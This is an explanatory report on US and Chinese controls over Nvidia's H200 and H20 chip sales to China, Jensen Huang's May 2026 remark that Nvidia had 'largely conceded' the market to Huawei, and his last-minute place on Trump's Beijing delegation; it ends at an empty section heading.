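# Jensen Huang's remark that Nvidia had conceded China's AI chip market to Huawei, and his place on Trump's Beijing trip

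## How an Nvidia chip sale to China is approved or blocked

In May 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, joined President Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing. About a week later he told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market for AI chips to Huawei. The American and Chinese governments must both agree to each sale of an Nvidia AI chip in China, and for much of 2025 and 2026 at least one of them did not.

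An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models. Training means adjusting a model using enormous quantities of data. Using the finished model to produce answers is called inference. Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processors, or GPUs. The company first designed GPUs to draw computer games, but they also suit the arithmetic of AI because they carry out thousands of simple calculations at once.

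Nvidia is based in Santa Clara, California. Nvidia (2026) reported to the US securities regulator that its data-centre business, which includes the AI chips, brought in $89.0 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026. It designs its chips but has other companies make them, mainly TSMC of Taiwan, and this affects how the US government collects its share of a sale to China.

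Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, also designs AI chips under the name Ascend. The United States cut it off from some of the most powerful chips and chipmaking machinery in 2019 and later extended such limits to China in general. Chinese firms have been trying to become self-sufficient ever since. Industry analysts cited in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) consider the newest Ascend series, the 950, roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures.

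The dispute centres on two Nvidia chips, the H200 and the H20. The H200 was the most powerful AI chip on the market until late 2024, when Nvidia introduced its Blackwell generation. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to fit earlier US limits. Goel (2026) reports in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20 and at least two generations behind Nvidia's best.

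### One sale, step by step

Suppose a Chinese internet company such as Alibaba wants to buy H200s under the rules in force in October 2026. The first test is a performance threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, sorts chips by total processing performance and memory bandwidth. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, so doubling a chip's speed by halving the length of those numbers does not change its score. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory.

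The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets thresholds of 21,000 for processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. Officials review applications for chips below both thresholds, such as the H200 and AMD's competing MI325X, case by case. Chips above either threshold, including Blackwell, face a "presumption of denial", which means officials refuse a license by default. Many gaming and workstation processors fall outside the controls, and Nvidia ships those to China freely. The stated reason for the thresholds is to keep the United States technologically ahead.

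The exporter next needs an export licence, the Commerce Department's permission to sell a controlled product to a foreign buyer. To get one, it must certify that it meets a long list of conditions, some of which protect American customers. The H200 sales must not delay any order from a user in the United States or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for such users. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered about two million H200s by January 2026. Nvidia could fill those orders in full only if it had shipped four million H200s for use in the United States.

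The Chinese buyer also may not put the chips to military use. It must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, meaning use of the chips over a network by someone who neither owns nor imports them. The application must list remote users who are in, or belong to groups based in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Finally, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test samples from each shipment, on American soil, to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The bureau and other reviewing agencies can refuse the licence at this point on the grounds in the rule, which are American supply, military use and weak security at the customer's site.

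A licence also limits how many chips each customer can buy, though sources disagree on the limit. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 H200s, and coverage of the approvals in May repeated that number. The Financial Times put the limit at 100,000 in August. The Next Web found no record of a revision, so 75,000 is the better-supported figure.

The US government also collects a payment on the chips, through a 25% import tariff. When Trump announced the H200 decision, he said that 25% would go to the United States, which Goel, like much of the press, describes as a share of Nvidia's revenue. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the January rule offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. A shipment straight from Taiwan to China would still face a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department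 Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The chips therefore have to enter the United States, where the laboratory tests them, and they incur the tariff on the way in. The administration introduced the tariff alongside the licensing rule and with the same performance thresholds, according to another law firm, Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the import instead.

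The tariff makes a sale less attractive to the seller, though nobody vetoes sales at this step. Nvidia told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its Chinese customers and did not expect to.

After the United States allows a sale, the Chinese buyer still needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that companies must state how many chips they need and why. The customs service can also hold chips at the border. According to officials and press reports, these controls are meant to protect China's own chip industry and guard against possible cybersecurity risks from American processors. Most of what outsiders know about the procedure comes from journalists citing unnamed people, so its details are less certain than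 those of the American rule, which is published in the Federal Register.

Beijing also distinguishes between owning a chip and bringing it into the mainland. Chinese regulators have told companies that they may send H200s to Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border, and use them there. Engineers on the mainland can then work with the chips remotely. The chips still need an American licence, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but Beijing does not have to admit them through mainland customs. Hong Kong has little spare data-centre space or electricity, so it can take only a limited number of chips.

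Since October 2023, US rules have also required a licence for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, and on 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance saying that it would enforce this. At a congressional hearing in July, the Republican representative Bill Huizenga attacked the guidance for letting Chinese firms keep Blackwell chips they had already obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, answered that such firms should report the violation themselves, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia can also refuse customers, and in July it removed more than half of its Asian customers from an internal list of approved buyers.

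### The American decisions, 2022 to 2026

The controls began in August 2022, when the US government announced licensing requirements covering Nvidia's A100 and H100, its leading AI chips at the time. Nvidia responded with slower versions for China, the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the government extended the requirements to those chips, and Nvidia then designed the H20.

Nvidia could sell the H20 without a licence until 9 April 2025, when the government told the company that it now needed one. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which data passes between chips. Nvidia had limited the H20's processing power to satisfy the older rules, so officials targeted the features in which the chip was still strong. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the notice arrived. It could not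 ship another $2.5 billion worth, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed (Nvidia, 2025).

The government reversed its position within about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it of licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips, a condition unprecedented in US export control. The arrangement's legal standing was unclear. Fortune (2025) reported that on an earnings call that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, spoke of an "expectation" that the government had expressed.

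The date of the first H20 licences is slightly uncertain. Another article in Fortune (2025) gives July, while Nvidia's filing of August 2026 gives August. Nvidia's date is more reliable because the company received the licences, and July better fits the assurance that licences would be granted than their actual issue.

Accounts of the H200 decision vary more widely, dating it to December 2025, January 2026 or February 2026, because the approval came in three steps. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for the 25%, but his announcement did not license any sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on 15 January. It changed the standard by which officials would judge licence applications. The first licences followed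 in February, for what Nvidia called small amounts of H200s to specific customers.

By Trump's trip in May, the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the retailer JD.com, along with a few distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. In July, Reuters reported that the department had added a unit of the telecoms firm ZTE and two other Chinese companies to those allowed to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips.

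The H200 terms let China buy a far stronger chip than the H20, under a published rule instead of an informal understanding. But they raised Washington's cut from 15% to 25% and tied how much China could buy to how much American customers had already received. Kessler defended the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, saying controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The thinking is that Chinese developers who build on American chips keep the American industry at the centre of the field.

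Critics replied that the chips themselves were the problem. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argued that the sales would triple the computing power China would add in the following year and divert scarce chips from American firms, The National reported during the May visit. The rule addresses the second concern directly by requiring exporters to certify that no American order will be delayed. It does much less about the first. The 50% limit keeps China's purchases below America's, but half of a very large number could still add a lot to the computing power of Chinese laboratories. The actual increase depended on how many chips China let in.

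### How Beijing held back purchases that Washington had allowed

The pattern started with the H20. In 2025 some American legislators proposed that chipmakers build in features to track chips or disable them remotely. The Chinese government then publicly asked whether the H20 already had such vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied it, but the question discouraged customers. On 15 September 2025 China's antitrust regulator provisionally found that Nvidia had broken the terms on which China had approved its purchase of the networking company Mellanox, because it had offered Chinese customers degraded products. Nvidia had degraded them to comply with US law.

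By November 2025 Nvidia had earned only about $50 million under the H20 licences, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025), compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter before the April restriction.

Beijing handled the H200 in a similar way, with more changes of direction. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had already said that China was "rejecting" the chip when the American rule appeared in January 2026 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Chinese customs blocked H200s that month. About two weeks later, Beijing appeared to relent. TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) carried a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had permission to buy more than 400,000 between them.

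Those approvals were conditional and did not lead to imports. On 21 May, four months after the report, MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reported that Beijing had not yet formally approved H200 imports. Kress said the same month that Nvidia did not know whether China would allow any in. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, blamed the Chinese central government, which he said wanted companies to keep their investment in the domestic industry. His department had granted the licences, so he had an interest in blaming Beijing, but his explanation matches the Chinese reasons reported elsewhere.

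China's government turns away chips that the country's leading companies had tried to order by the million because the companies and the state want different things. Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips for inference, but most still depend on Nvidia for training, where they compete with American laboratories and run short of computing power. Officials have the longer-term aim of improving China's own chips. Huawei and other Chinese designers need orders to improve, and they lose one with every H200 that Alibaba buys. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, who advises China's foreign ministry, told Ng (2026), in *Would Jensen Huang’s fall dent China’s AI ambitions?*, that China has competing camps on whether to keep buying American chips or concentrate on domestic ones.

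In July 2026, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could now buy some H200s, though the total might stay under 200,000. Analysts cited by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, saw this as a temporary measure to relieve a shortage of computing power for training, and thought self-sufficiency was still the goal. The first small batches arrived over the following weeks. Even then, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that companies had to keep most of the chips the US allowed them to buy outside the mainland. That condition gives Chinese developers some of the computing power they lack while leaving the home market largely to Huawei and its domestic competitors.

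In mid-September, the South Korean report *젠슨 황, 시진핑 방미 만찬 참석⋯中 돌파구 찾나* (정, 2026) still described a trade that the United States permitted and China restricted. By October 2026, therefore, China was the main obstacle to H200 sales, while US restrictions blocked Blackwell sales regardless of China's position.

The two obstacles are connected, so Beijing is not solely responsible for the missing H200 sales. By the time Trump agreed to allow H200 sales, American controls had been pushing Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers for more than three years. Washington had also shown with the H20 that it could block a chip it had previously allowed. According to Wu, Chinese officials concluded that the United States can tighten its restrictions at any time, so China has to depend on itself. An American licence could not remove that worry, because Washington could revoke it.

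## What Huang said in May 2026 and whether the figures support it

Huang made the remark to Sara Eisen of the business channel CNBC on the day Nvidia published its results for the quarter to 26 April 2026. In CNBC's article on the interview, which Ubirata Online (2026) reposted in full, he said that demand in China was "quite large" and that Huawei was "very, very strong", had just had a record year and would very likely have an extraordinary one next. He said the local chip companies were "doing quite well, because we've evacuated that market", and added, "We've really largely conceded that market to them." OODA Loop's *Nvidia says it has ‘largely conceded’ China’s AI chip market to Huawei* reproduces the opening of the article with the same wording.

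Huang also said he did not expect to sell in China again soon and had told analysts and investors "to expect nothing". But he said Nvidia "would be more than delighted to serve the market" because it had many customers and partners in the country and had been there for 30 years.

Huang is therefore claiming that Nvidia has left the Chinese market for AI chips, that Huawei and other Chinese makers are strong, that they are doing well because Nvidia left, and that Nvidia would go back if it could. CNBC's opening sentence adds that US export restrictions are reshaping the market. Huang does not mention the restrictions in the sentences CNBC quotes, but he may well have done so elsewhere in the interview, since eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that he told CNBC that export controls had pushed Chinese AI companies towards domestic suppliers.

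### The date and the word "ceded"

The interview came out on 20 May. Nvidia held its call with analysts at 5 p.m. Eastern time that day, after releasing its results. Ground News, which tracks when outlets publish their stories, dates CNBC's video to 20 May in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026), time-stamped 2:30 a.m. Eastern on 21 May, quotes from the interview, so the quotations were public before anything CNBC broadcast during that day's trading.

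The Wccftech article is also an early source of "ceded". Its first sentence says Huang lamented that his firm had "conceded" China to local companies. Huang used only that verb, but the next sentence says he described the market as "ceded", and the article adds a little later that Nvidia "had had to abdicate" it.

"Conceded" and "ceded" overlap in meaning, but "ceded" makes Nvidia's absence sound more deliberate. A state cedes territory, usually by a formal act, while a candidate concedes an election to an opponent who is winning. The paraphrase also drops "largely", a qualification 정 kept in the September report by writing that Nvidia had given up a considerable part of the market.

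Huang himself used the word "cede" in written remarks to Congress in December 2026, saying that the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). That was a warning about American policy rather than a description of Nvidia's sales, which he had given in May.

### What "expect nothing" meant for investors

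*What Nvidia’s CEO told Fortune about China* (Nusca, 2026) reports that since August 2025 Nvidia has left China out of its guidance, the forecast of next-quarter revenue it publishes for investors. On 20 May NVIDIA (2026) forecast $91.0 billion for the following quarter, plus or minus 2%, assuming no revenue from data-centre computing products sold to China. Kress told analysts this was because, although the US government had approved licences for the H200, "we have yet to generate any revenue" (NVIDIA, *Q1 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026).

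So investors already knew what Huang told CNBC's viewers about the forecast. He had a reason to repeat it that week, because he had just come back from Beijing with the president, and with American licences in place an investor might easily have expected some Chinese revenue. Miami Herald's *Jensen Huang quietly reveals Nvidia's biggest China bet* likewise noted for shareholders that no deliveries had followed the approvals, and that investors cared about the difference.

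Nvidia had also seen the risk of counting on sales to China in 2025. After the H20 licence requirement came in that April, the company told investors to expect about $8 billion less revenue in the next quarter, according to a summary of the call, *NVIDIA Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. If the forecast for China is zero, a new ban cannot cause a shortfall, and any sale exceeds the forecast. This gives a chief executive a reason to sound gloomy even when he thinks sales are fairly likely. "Expect nothing" is therefore good evidence of how Nvidia managed its forecasts, but weaker evidence of how likely Huang thought sales were.

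Nvidia could afford to leave China out because the rest of its business was growing so fast. Revenue for the quarter was $81.62 billion, up 85% from $44.06 billion a year earlier and up $13.5 billion from the previous quarter. In 2025 Huang had valued China's AI market at $50 billion. If he meant a yearly figure, the whole market would bring in $12.5 billion a quarter, slightly less than Nvidia's $13.5 billion increase.

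Nvidia's shares nevertheless fell by about 1.6% in after-hours trading, according to Wealth Professional's *Nvidia revenue jumps but shares slide for third time after earnings*. The China remark was probably not the cause, since the shares had also slid after earlier results, some analysts expected growth to slow, and Nvidia's forecasts had excluded China for nine months. The next quarter's revenue was $96.2 billion, $5.2 billion above the middle of the May forecast.

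### What Huang said before and after

Huang had been describing the loss of China in similar terms for months. In October 2025 he told an interviewer from Citadel Securities, a trading firm, that Nvidia's market share there had fallen from 95% to 0%, and that he could not imagine any policymaker approving of the result (Ma (2025), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*).

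A few weeks before the CNBC interview, Huang said on the podcast of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero". PC Gamer's *In China, we have now dropped to zero* reports that he also said "conceding an entire market the size of China" probably made little strategic sense and had "already largely backfired". He used "concede" and "largely" again on CNBC. On the podcast he was criticising a national policy, but someone who heard only "we've conceded" on CNBC could take it for a business decision by Nvidia. Given the podcast remarks, he probably meant that the US government had given up the market on the company's behalf.

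He was less consistent about the future. On 18 May he told Bloomberg Television that "over time, the market will open" (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia CEO says he believes China market will open over time*). He also said that the Chinese government had to decide how much to protect its domestic market, according to The Financial News' *Jensen Huang Says China Will Eventually Open Its AI Chip Market* (2026). In the CNBC interview two days later, he had no expectations. The statements are compatible, since guidance covers three months and "over time" could mean years, but each on its own gives a very different idea of Nvidia's prospects.

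At about the same time, Huang said that China had "more than ample" technology for national security. Fox Business reported the comment in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* (2026), a headline that seems to contradict what he said about demand by suggesting that China has no use for Nvidia. But China could have enough chips for its armed forces while Alibaba and Tencent are still short of them.

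In June Huang told the Associated Press, in an interview quoted by ABC News, that Nvidia had held about 95% of the market before export controls shut it out. He said "we were competing just fine" and called Nvidia's Chinese competitors "giants". In mid-October he told Fortune that the opportunity in China was "large and growing" and that Nvidia "could be of great service" there. He expected a "natural tension" between Washington and Beijing to last a long time, and he still would not give shareholders a forecast for China. Nusca published these comments in November.

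These statements and the CNBC interview show that Huang never announced a withdrawal. Throughout the year he said that Nvidia had lost the market, that it had not lost it in fair competition, and that he wanted it back. The 95% figure is important to his account because it is his evidence that Nvidia was winning until governments stepped in.

### How much of the market Nvidia lost

Huang gave no date for the 95% figure. "Before the export control" could mean before the first restrictions in 2022 or before the H20 notice of April 2025. Independent estimates for 2025 are far lower. Bernstein, a brokerage firm, put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market that year at about 40%, roughly equal to Huawei's, according to ABC News. In an interview for *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, put it at 55%.

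Those figures cover the whole of 2025, so they cannot show whether Nvidia had 95% in some earlier year. They do make it hard to believe that Nvidia went from 95% to nothing in one step in April 2025. Suppose that it held 95% of sales until 9 April, sold nothing afterwards, and that the market as a whole sold evenly through the year. The 99 days to 9 April are 27% of the year, which gives

0.95 × 99 / 365 ≈ 26%.

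Both estimates are well above that, and a lower starting share would widen the gap. Chinese customers may have stocked up before the restriction. The analysts may also have counted chips that reached China by other routes, or measured share by something other than revenue. In any case, Huang's 0% in October 2025 described Nvidia's sales at that moment, while an annual estimate includes the months when it was still selling.

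For 2026 Bernstein predicted a share of around 8%. That fits "largely conceded" rather well, and better than it fits "zero".

Nvidia's accounts are also consistent with Huang's remark. CNBC wrote that China once supplied at least a fifth of the company's data-centre revenue. In the quarter to April 2025, data-centre revenue was $39 billion, according to NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), and H20s sold before the licence requirement made up $4.6 billion of it, or about 12%. If Nvidia had also been able to ship the $2.5 billion of H20s it was left holding orders for, China's share would have been about 17%. A year later, Nvidia had licences to sell the H200, a much stronger chip, but had earned nothing from it in China.

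"Evacuated" still goes too far in one respect, because Chinese companies use many Nvidia chips outside China. Kok and colleagues also cite Wang's estimate that Chinese firms get about 30% of their AI computing power from data centres abroad. Before new US rules intervened in November 2026, bankers were working on a proposed $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Malaysia that would serve ByteDance. The money for those chips would ultimately come from Chinese demand, even though the chips would go to Malaysia. Huang's zero, like any market share that counts only chips delivered to China, leaves out this business.

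### How strong Huawei is

Huang gave no numbers for Huawei's record year. Bernstein expected Huawei's share of the Chinese market to reach about 50% in 2026, and Antonia Hmaidi of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, told the Associated Press that Huawei now leads in China.

Bernstein's forecast also gives a rough idea of who took over Nvidia's business. Nvidia's share falls 32 percentage points, from 40% in 2025 to 8% in 2026, while Huawei's rises only about 10, from roughly 40% to 50%. The other 22 points go to the remaining suppliers, whose combined share doubles from about 20% to about 42%. Some of those suppliers may be foreign, such as AMD, but most are presumably Chinese. CNBC summarized Huang's remark as conceding the market to Huawei, but his "them" followed a sentence about both Huawei and the local chip companies. If he meant all of them, his remark fits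 Bernstein's numbers better than CNBC's summary does.

Huawei's newest Ascend chips can compete with the H200, the best AI chip Nvidia is allowed to sell in China, but they are well behind what Nvidia sells elsewhere. The best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's, according to estimates cited by Wccftech. Even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, their combined computing power would be 4% of Nvidia's.

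American limits on chipmaking machinery explain part of that gap, because they leave Huawei and other Chinese designers with older manufacturing methods. Huawei compensates by linking thousands of chips into a single computing cluster. He Tingbo, who runs its semiconductor business, said "we have found pretty good solutions", and that she did not know whether Huawei or its rivals would advance faster. But these clusters need more chips to do the same work, and China does not have enough.

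Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, said in June that demand for AI chips in China exceeded supply. The shortage had worsened by late November, when Benjamin Ho, a research strategist at the investment bank Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that the factories of SMIC, a leading Chinese chip manufacturer, were running at 98% of capacity. Buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, he said. He expected Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they had invested early in their own data centres and hardware. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would have to rent computing power from those rivals.

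The November rules, which restrict how much computing power overseas data centres can provide to Chinese clients, worsened an existing shortage. Reuters had reported on 12 November, four days before the announcement, that Chinese companies were scrambling for capacity abroad. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said that reduced access to advanced computing could delay a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model.

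Before the rules, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that Chinese firms would be able to use the equivalent of about one million Nvidia H100 chips in overseas data centres at the end of 2026, and 2.8 million a year later. If one million is about 30% of what Chinese firms have, as Wang's estimate suggests, their total is equivalent to about 3.3 million H100s. This figure combines two researchers' work, so it is only a rough guide to scale. Domestic chipmakers would find it hard to replace the overseas share quickly because SMIC has almost no spare capacity.

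Huawei leads China's AI chip market and can sell nearly everything it makes, but it is much weaker as a replacement for Nvidia. A company normally concedes a market when customers prefer a competitor's product, but many of China's largest AI developers would still buy Nvidia's chips if the US and Chinese governments let them.

### Whether Chinese chipmakers are doing well because Nvidia left

The evidence least clearly supports the part of Huang's remark that says "because we've evacuated that market." American controls explain the start of Nvidia's absence much better than its continuation. The US government stopped the H20 in April 2025, and "evacuated" describes that episode well enough. But by May 2026 Nvidia had American licences, and the chips were still not getting into China. Trump said that China's policy of self-sufficiency was blocking purchases, according to Caixin Global's *Nvidia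 still not sure it can sell H200 chips in China* (2026). Huang himself had said two days before the CNBC interview that the choice lay with the Chinese government.

It is also uncertain how much Nvidia's absence helped Chinese chip designers. Customers who could not buy from Nvidia had to buy from domestic suppliers, and those orders brought local designers money and experience. But Wccftech mentions reports that some of Huawei's growth came from government pressure on buyers. Such pressure would have won Huawei orders even if Nvidia's chips had been on sale.

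The shortage also weakens Huang's explanation. If the factories are nearly full, Chinese designers cannot sell many more chips, however few competitors they have. They could probably sell almost as many with Nvidia in the market, because there would still be unmet demand. On this view, Nvidia's absence mainly leaves Chinese AI developers with less computing power in the short term, and Huawei benefits only modestly.

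Over several years the effect could be larger. High prices and guaranteed customers make it easier to justify building new factories, and developers who have adapted their software to Ascend chips have less reason to switch back. This is the stronger version of Huang's argument, and he returned to it in December, when he told Congress that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry. Sales figures for 2026 show Chinese chipmakers gaining share in Nvidia's absence, but they cannot settle the argument, because the same thing would happen if Beijing's industrial policy were the main cause.

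### What the H200 deliveries since July were worth

Some H200s reached China after the interview. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), published on 19 August, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 in the preceding weeks, and that a few other Chinese companies could soon get similar amounts. A Hong Kong account of the same report, which originated with the Financial Times, is 信報財經新聞's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*. It adds that Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mostly reserved for Chinese customers, and that Lenovo and other partners had told those customers they could start ordering again.

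How much money is that? The price ByteDance and Tencent paid is not public, so take $30,000 a chip as a round number for illustration:

20,000 chips × $30,000 = $600 million.

The $600 million in deliveries would amount to about 0.7% of the $81.62 billion in quarterly revenue that Nvidia had just announced when Huang spoke to CNBC, and about 0.6% of the $96.2 billion it reported for the quarter to 26 July.

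The conclusion does not depend much on the assumed price. Each of the 20,000 chips would have had to sell for about $48,000 for the deliveries to reach 1% of the July quarter's revenue. Nvidia's May forecast also allowed for an error of 2% either way, or about $1.8 billion, which is three times the assumed value of the deliveries. Analysts who left China out of their forecasts, as Huang advised, would therefore have introduced only a small error.

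At the same assumed price, the 500,000 H200s that stayed in stock would bring in $15 billion, or about 16% of the July quarter's revenue. Nvidia was making negligible sales in China but could have made significant ones, which helps explain why Huang could call the market "largely conceded" in May and "large and growing" in October.

James judged in August that the deliveries had come too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already cornered the Chinese market. Bernstein's forecast market shares are consistent with that. But buyers faced year-long waits in November, which suggests that many would have bought more H200s if officials had allowed it. Reuters reported on 5 November that Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter the mainland from Hong Kong.

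Later that month, in the 11 days between the announcement of Huang's resignation and his reinstatement, Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China, although Washington had approved the sales. Huang was back in charge by 1 December, when he told members of Congress that Nvidia should be able to sell chips to China within limits set for national security.

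## What Huang's presence on Trump's Beijing trip did and did not achieve

Trump's Beijing summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping ended on 15 May 2026, and Huang gave the CNBC interview five days later. In March, Huang had said that Nvidia had American permission to ship H200 chips to "many customers" in China, had received purchase orders and was starting up production. By the time of the summit, the customers had told Nvidia that they could not complete the purchases, according to an unnamed person cited in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang added to Trump delegation for Xi summit* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint.

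### The late invitation

Hoffman (2026) reported on 7 May, in *Trump administration plans to invite CEOs from Nvidia, Apple, Exxon*, that the White House planned to invite Huang on the trip. Huang told CNBC the same day that it would be "a privilege" to go if invited. But the list of 17 American chief executives that the White House released on 11 May did not include him, according to Feng and Ji (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang joins Trump’s trip to China at last minute*. His omission was a surprise, since he had joined Trump's visits to the Middle East and Britain the year before. ThePrint's *Trump’s China delegation includes Elon Musk, Tim Cook* (2026) noted that he had also seen the president in Washington as recently as April.

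The White House left Huang off the invitation list because it wanted to concentrate on agriculture and aviation, according to a Reuters report relayed by Semafor. The administration also signalled that chips were not on the formal agenda. Those reasons are hard to reconcile with its invitations to the heads of Micron and Qualcomm, which both make chips.

The political explanation fits better. Republicans who favour a hard line on China had attacked Trump's decision to allow H200 sales. People familiar with the conversations told Semafor that Huang and Trump had discussed how Nvidia's presence could bring unwanted scrutiny, and one of them said that staying at home would spare everyone some "awkward conversations". The commentator Chen adds in *From Missing Name to Main Character* that some advisers feared Trump would look weak if he brought Huang and Beijing still refused the H200. They were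 right that Beijing might not give way.

According to most accounts, Trump phoned Huang on the morning of Tuesday 12 May after seeing reports that Huang was not coming. Huang flew to Anchorage, Alaska, where Air Force One was stopping to refuel. RTHK's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang joins Trump on China visit* (2026) reported that White House reporters saw him board, and the White House confirmed it.

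The evidence for the phone call is weaker than the evidence that Huang boarded. RTHK, Semafor and Bloomberg each attribute the call to one unnamed person, possibly the same one. Steven Cheung, a White House spokesman, said that Huang's schedule had changed and "it just happened to work out", and that he was not aware of an earlier call from Trump. Unnamed people at Nvidia told the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the arrangement had been in preparation for two days, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Those preparations would have begun at about the time the White House published a list without Huang on it. The call and the preparations could both have happened if aides were still discussing a seat for Huang when Trump settled the matter by phone.

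Trump's version is the least credible. In a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Trump Overruled His Own Staff to Bring 'Great Jensen Huang' to Beijing*, he called the claim that Huang had not been invited "FAKE NEWS". But according to Chen, Nvidia had confirmed on 11 May that Huang had no invitation.

If Trump did call because of the press coverage, the invitation is poor evidence that his negotiators had a plan for the H200. In his post, Trump promised that his "very first request" to Xi would be to "open up" China to the executives travelling with him, but he did not mention chips. Investors were more hopeful, and Nvidia's shares extended their gains to more than 3% in after-hours trading.

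### Huang's days in Beijing

The delegation landed on 13 May. An AFP photograph published by Channels TV (2026) shows China's vice-president, Han Zheng, and others at the airport greeting its members, including Huang and Tesla's Elon Musk.

Xi held the welcome ceremony the next day on the plaza outside the east gate of the Great Hall of the People, and Huang attended. A captioned photograph in a gallery by Caixin Global (2026) shows him in the back row of the American party, and a Reuters photograph in Aaj News' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) shows him leaving afterwards. The Washington Examiner's *Trump and Cabinet officials welcomed by Xi* (2026) lists him among the people Xi and other Chinese officials greeted.

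Later that day Huang and the other executives met Li Qiang, China's premier. Business leaders also took part in the talks between Trump and Xi. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said "15 to 17" chief executives had spoken there about their companies' issues, according to Reuters reporters Chen, Lawder and colleagues. Huang may have been one of them.

He also attended the state banquet in the Great Hall that evening, where the Associated Press photographed him. Reuters confirmed his attendance in a September report, which AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia CEO to attend Trump dinner for Xi, source says* (2026). The hosts left some of China's most prominent business leaders off the guest list, as The Wire China pointed out in *The Chinese Companies That Made the Trump-Xi Dinner Cut* (2026), so he had less chance to meet Chinese executives there than he might have had.

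Huang's public remarks were friendly and general. He told the state broadcaster CCTV that he hoped Trump and Xi would build on their good relationship to improve ties between the two countries, according to *Nvidia CEO hopes Trump and Xi will improve two-way ties, CCTV says* (Baptista, 2026). He ate noodles and pastries in Nanluoguxiang, a historic alley, where people photographed him. On 15 May he told reporters at the Shichahai lakes, "I love China", as shown in the video *‘I love China,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang during Beijing summit tour* (Singer and Li, 2026).

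### What a seat in the delegation could do for Nvidia

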